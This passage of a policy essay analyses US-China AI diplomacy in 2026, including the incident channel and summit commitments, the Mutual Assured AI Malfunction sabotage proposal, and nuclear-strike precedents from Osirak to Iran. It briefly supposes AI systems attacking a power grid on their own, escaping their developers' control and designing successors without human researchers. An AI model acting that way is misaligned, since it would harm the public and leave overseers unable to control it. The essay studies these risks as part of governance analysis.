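Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, a category that could cover anything from a stolen model to an AI system attacking a power grid on its own. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific, requiring each to tell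 the other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and lead to war.

A government may also hesitate to use the channel, because reporting that its model has broken into foreign computers would reveal what the model can do and how poorly its developers controlled it. Inspections carry a similar risk of exposure, but a government using the channel can choose what to disclose. It has the most reason to call when its rival is likely to notice the damage anyway and might mistake an accident for an attack.

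### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more definite, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

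The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal and does not mention guardrails, military decisions or the dialogue. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, or the Americans may have treated a friendly conversation as an agreement. Until Beijing confirms the military commitment, Washington will find it hard to accuse China of breaking it.

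Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. The presidents' meeting may have counted as that round, but Ng reports that it lasted only an hour, and the presidents also had to discuss trade, Iran and Taiwan. Neither side has published any exchange of testing methods, and it is not publicly known whether the incident channel is working.

### What the agreements restrain

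| Item | Who has announced it | What it covers | Limit on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Both | Use | None |
| Dialogue on AI, May and September 2026 | Both | Communication | None |
| Keeping models from non-state groups, May 2026 | United States, as a plan | Access | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both | Communication | None |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | United States, as a plan | Communication | None |
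| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | United States | Use | None |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | United States | Undefined | None so far |

The military commitment would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and a person who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is technically involved. Other countries could not easily check how carefully anyone had considered the decision. A government could also keep the commitment while building the most capable military AI in the world. Bessent said as much when he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition".

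Keeping models from non-state groups could have larger effects if the two governments took it seriously. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open source, so terrorists and criminals can get them as easily as anyone else. A strict rule would therefore stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models as open source, although they could still train them. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to demand this in the talks, because Beijing would see it as an attempt to make Chinese AI less competitive. The American government has also encouraged its own companies to publish open models.

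Testing before release is similar. A bad result might delay a product, but the developer would already have trained the model and could still use it internally.

The incident channel may do the most to make a later limit possible, because it could change how dangerous governments think racing is. In the stag hunt described earlier, each rival thought racing dangerous enough to hold back if the other did. Reports of serious accidents might persuade a government of that danger, but the government might also take a rival's accident as proof that the rival is incompetent.

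So far the talks have done little to convince either government that the other would stop. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents have rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow development. In the worked example of a great power, the value of stopping falls from −26 to −76 if the power is certain its rival will continue, while continuing is still worth 20.

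### What the two governments want

Trump opposes global AI rules. At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that he also said he would not allow strong rules to control the technology. This position can be consistent with his support for minimum guardrails, since two countries can agree on modest measures without a worldwide regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, drew that distinction in September when he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

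Bessent has linked the talks to America's lead. In his May interview he said that Washington would discuss guardrails with Beijing because the Chinese were "substantially behind us", though they had a very advanced industry. In November he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right about why the talks are happening, an agreement to limit development will be difficult to reach, because a large lead may persuade China to negotiate but also gives Washington less reason to accept a limit that would end that lead.

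China asks for more international cooperation. Guo said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that the bilateral dialogue was another important path (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). A month later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts…*, 2026).

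Neither Xi nor Wang proposed a limit on training, though their statements make Beijing sound keener on restraint than Washington. China gives up little by supporting global rules while the United States refuses them, and its support appeals to countries that dislike being left out. Washington has not offered a real limit, so it is unclear whether Beijing would accept one.

### A foundation or a substitute?

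Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published an assessment that the Beijing summit had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. After the Washington summit, analysts told reporters that new working groups could stop disputes from escalating, despite the lack of a major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). DigiChina, however, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

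Other writers disagree about whether the talks should aim at limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects no arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both aims too ambitious. They want experts to exchange methods regularly, with neither side making its safety measures conditional on the other's. Red lines might follow once the two governments trust each other more.

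Their approach has a good chance of producing useful meetings because it requires neither government to give anything up. For the same reason, it could succeed completely without slowing either country's AI. A president facing demands for limits could point to the dialogue as proof of action. No direct evidence shows that either president is using the talks this way, but the published terms would not prevent it.

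Cold War history partly supports the optimists. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a ban on most nuclear tests. But negotiators had been working on the test ban since 1958, and limits on missiles took until 1972. Governments have less time to build trust over AI. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would have roughly tripled in the six months between the Beijing and Shenzhen summits.

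Requiring each country to tell the other about its AI work, such as the date and size of each very large training run, would be a better sign of progress than another summit. This would not limit the work, but it would give inspectors specific claims to check later.

### Trade, Taiwan and chips

The same officials negotiate AI and trade, largely on the same timetable. In New York, they discussed both AI and tariffs. In September, they extended their trade truce by only two months, to January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports American complaints that China was delivering too few rare earths and buying less farm produce than it had promised. In May, China had promised to address shortages of four named metals. The two governments are also negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country.

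Combining the subjects gives AI the attention of senior officials who can make decisions, but AI then competes with subjects on which the presidents can show results sooner. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and could help build trust. A farm deal also has obvious political benefits for Trump.

Chip controls have so far stayed outside the safety talks. Washington announced its latest restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, but the presidents still discussed AI safety. This fits McGuire's view that tighter controls need not prevent cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep the two subjects apart, and explicitly reject offering China better chips in return for restraint. Keeping them apart protects the talks from disputes over chips, but rules out the most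 obvious reward Washington could offer for limiting development.

Taiwan is the subject most likely to end the talks suddenly. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi moved straight from AI safety to Taiwan and urged Washington to avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to the island. It could also suspend the AI dialogue over Taiwan, and a crisis there is when the two militaries would most need a working incident channel.

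## Whether diplomacy works without a threat of force behind it

The American and Chinese statements on AI set no penalty for a government that ignores them. Some writers think every purely diplomatic agreement is also weak, because a government that badly wants superintelligence could sign, cheat and accept the sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues write, "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged."

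There is a good case that diplomacy needs a threat of force behind it. In the earlier worked example, only an enormous punishment would make the great power stop, and it is hard to think of a trade sanction that would hurt the United States or China that much. Sanctions on Iran took more than eight years to produce a deal, which may be too slow for AI. In Bas and Coe's model, the prospect of war gives two rivals something to bargain over. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want some of the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, so each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

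Some supporters of a treaty agree that diplomacy needs a threat of force behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, could begin without a treaty. A state close to building a superintelligence may be able to dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger them all if it doesn't. Its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project in both cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues think those rivals have the means, because frontier projects are large and poorly protected. A government that understands this expects to lose its project before finishing it, and so does not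 attempt it.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. But under MAIM a state threatens to act first rather than to retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this stand-off already exists and want governments to make it safer. Rivals would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how their response would escalate. They would agree not to fortify their data centres and would build them away from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, which would help it avoid sabotaging ordinary AI services.

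The worked example shows why the threat has to be mutual. If sabotage would cut the great power's chance of success from 50 to 10 per cent and the other numbers stay the same, continuing is worth −20 and stopping −26, so it continues. If its rival is equally exposed to sabotage, the extra loss from stopping alone falls from 100 to 20. Stopping is then worth 14, and the great power stops. This calculation still includes the original reward and diplomatic punishment. Without them, continuing would be worth 0 and stopping −10, so even mutual sabotage would need some diplomacy to make the great power stop.

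### Knowing when to act

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* argues that AI development has no trigger for retaliation as obvious as a nuclear attack, because a state can approach superintelligence in small steps and its rival may not be able to tell how dangerous the latest system is. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that a finished model can gain abilities through later improvements. It also finds the argument that threats of sabotage can secure inspections circular, because a state would need those inspections to tell whether its rival had crossed the line that triggers sabotage.

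Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that one red line is clear enough, namely an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a severe cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how severe the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold.

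The comparison with infrastructure is weak, because everybody would notice if the power went out. A recursion could begin quietly in companies where AI already does much of the engineering, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information than METR had at Anthropic. MIRI's alternative seems better because it would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can observe. But countries would then also have to give up some useful AI.

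### Carrying out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney worry most that a nuclear-armed state could deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND research institute made a similar objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr has since repeated the argument. They also doubt that a believable threat would be enough, because a state that halts its project loses it much as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well continue and hope the rival doesn't attack.

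MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than end it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that became public in 2010, probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If rivals tied their threats to the riskiest methods, the state might choose safer ones. Ignoring every warning would also reveal how aggressive it was. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would persist against such resistance.

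Much of this reply defends slowing a project, whereas the original proposal aimed to prevent one. The RAND objection is also slightly overstated, because a state that stops voluntarily keeps chips it might lose in an attack and can use them for something else. This gives the state some reason to stop, though perhaps not enough if it expects superintelligence to make it permanently secure.

### A balance with enormous stakes

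MIRI argues that the threat of a delay to an AI project will not deter a government that hopes for lasting dominance or fears that a rival is about to achieve it. Other states would then have to threaten targets other than AI projects, and a dispute over a data centre could turn into a general war.

The RAND critics expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Misreading a rival's progress could start a war, and a state close to building superintelligence would have reason to hurry, because the finished system might protect it from attack. Mazarr adds that the nuclear peace held because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on rivals being ready to strike first.

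Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, which they argue would tempt frightened governments to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. Russia, for example, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Warnings, talks and inspections would at least let governments rely less on guesswork.

Ignoring sabotage would not remove the temptation to use it. But a declared threat gives every state a new reason to hide and protect its data centres, and Mazarr recommends that the United States do so. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Resilience would make a first strike less attractive, but it would also make a limit on compute much harder to check,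 because inspectors would have to find scattered and concealed chips. MAIM would keep data centres visible, but governments would have to leave some of their most valuable property open to attack.

### What attacks did to nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, so the record of such attacks is a reasonable test.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that the raid had mixed effects, though many people still cite it as proof that force works. Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm decision or a properly organised weapons programme. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and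 French engineers and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein set up a secret programme to enrich uranium. By one widely quoted estimate, Iraq's nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000.

The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, and Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Braut-Hegghammer judges that it was close to being able to make one. The 1991 Gulf War ended the programme through both bombing and the inspections that followed. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to admit UN inspectors, who found and dismantled much that the bombers had missed.

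Syria is a better example for supporters of force. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. President Bush had proposed exposing it and pressing Syria to dismantle it, but the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, did not want to wait. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than ten years, so Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could choose not to retaliate without being obviously humiliated. Nobody has shown that Syria tried to build another reactor, but it may have had reasons besides the raid not to try. It had relied on foreign help for this one, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war.

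In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities from the Second World War onwards and found that some had delayed the target's programme, but only in limited circumstances. Their earlier article found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, when the target was very autocratic and the two had fought before. Such governments are probably hard to persuade by any means. The same selection effect that makes sanctions look less effective therefore makes a simple comparison between force and diplomacy unfair to force.

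### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except perhaps one, at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

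Because of the attacks, the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of Iran's uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Since the 2025 strikes, inspectors have visited only the power station at Bushehr.

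The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June President Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely (Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026)). Iran has not let inspectors check the uranium, which casts doubt on what at first looked like a success for force combined with a reward. By December the talks had been stuck for months. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) identifies the Strait of Hormuz as the crucial dispute, while Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) puts the uranium first. On 5 December PBS News' *Iran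 says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described the war as having no end in sight.

American intelligence officials believe that Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is significantly more willing to seek nuclear weapons than his father and predecessor was, though Mojtaba has never publicly endorsed doing so (International Business Times' *U.S. Intelligence Believed Iran's Former Supreme Leader Opposed Nuclear Weapons* (2026)). A newspaper reported this assessment while the White House was considering further attacks, so it deserves some caution.

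*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran told the agency it could not discuss renewed monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Iran also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may well be using the threats as an excuse, but the threats make the excuse plausible. Pauly's assurance dilemma predicts this, and Coe and Vaynman would add that a country expecting more bombing has good reason not to reveal where its uranium is.

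Force has delayed Iran's nuclear programme, perhaps by years, because enrichment plants are expensive and slow to rebuild. But it has not yet ended the programme, and other governments know less about it than they did before the attacks. Attacks on data centres could likewise make an AI agreement harder to verify, because the target would probably expel any inspectors and move its remaining chips somewhere less visible.

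### Must force be used, threatened or merely possible?

| Programme | Military pressure from the state that wanted it to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | The United States considered an attack | Tested a bomb |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Began a secret weapons programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States drew up plans for a strike | Froze its plutonium work, but tested a bomb in 2006 |
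| Libya, 2003 | The United States had just invaded Iraq | Gave up its programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | No known second attempt |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States bombed it | Lost most enrichment plants; inspectors lost track of its uranium |
| South Korea, 1976; Taiwan, 1977 and 1988 | None | Stopped, though Taiwan resumed for a time |
| Sweden, 1960s; South Africa, 1989; Argentina and Brazil, 1990 | None | Renounced nuclear weapons |

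Diplomacy can work without anyone *using* force. Six of the countries in the table gave way or changed course without military pressure from the governments that wanted them to, and Libya gave up its programme without being attacked. Of the three countries that were attacked, only Syria seems to have stopped because of a single raid. Iraq's programme ended ten years after the raid on Osirak, through a war and the UN inspections that followed.

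Diplomacy can also work without anyone threatening force, but none of those six countries was an enemy of the United States. South Korea and Taiwan feared losing American protection because they had other enemies, so force mattered to them even though Washington never threatened to attack.

Agreements between the Cold War rivals are more relevant to the United States and China. When American satellites found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Washington did not threaten to bomb it. The treaty was backed by the prospect that the other side would also stop complying and build its own defences. Hendrycks and colleagues could point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale. But the other members of that treaty could not confirm the cheating for years, and a threat of force is little use against a violation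 that nobody can prove.

For adversaries, the best-supported claim is that diplomacy works only if force is *possible*. North Korea in 1994, Libya in 2003 and Iran between 2013 and 2015 all made concessions when an American attack was a real possibility. In June 1994 American officials were considering a strike on the reactor at Yongbyon, though they feared a war that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea offered to freeze its nuclear program.

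Three cases cannot prove that diplomacy needs a threat of force, especially since all three countries also received rewards. The claim is also hard to test because the United States could bomb almost any country. American aircraft could have attacked Sweden, for example, but the Swedish government does not seem to have worried about it. A threat should therefore count only if the target takes it seriously. Even a threat taken seriously is not always sufficient, since China faced one and still tested a nuclear bomb in 1964.

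Threatening force more openly does not seem to help. Qaddafi bought more centrifuges when he felt most threatened, and Mehta found that military force may have made states less likely to give up their programmes. The evidence suggests that keeping force as a quiet possibility, while credibly promising not to use it, works better than repeated public threats. It also suggests that diplomacy can work without a threat of force when the target depends on the state applying pressure or already has its own reasons to stop.

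### Threatening a nuclear-armed state

No country had nuclear weapons when its nuclear programme was attacked. China and the United States have many, so a threat of force against their AI projects would be harder to believe.

The closest precedent comes from 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. China by then had a small nuclear arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing in October. Fear of a much stronger state also pushed them into border talks, but they kept their nuclear weapons and built more.

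Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy long-range bombers from Russia's nuclear forces at bases deep inside the country, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon. But the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine did not use the threat of a raid to demand concessions.

A threat need not be very believable to work if the punishment would be terrible enough. In the worked example, the great power stops once the expected punishment exceeds 66. If war counts as a punishment of 1,000, a 7 per cent chance of war would be enough to stop it. But the government making the threat would have to accept the same risk, possibly again with each new model, and it would do that only if it thought a rival's AI endangered its survival. Mazarr finds that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to think so yet. If they did, their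 threats would be more believable, but an accidental war would also be more likely.

A threat of covert sabotage is more credible, because states already carry out sabotage in peacetime and can deny it. But sabotage mostly delays projects, and an attack large enough to end an American or Chinese project would risk nuclear war. If one of these two countries cheated on an agreement, the other's most credible response would probably be to resume its own AI development. That threat can deter cheating only while the compliant country still has the chips and engineers to catch up, which is a reason for an agreement to let its members keep both.
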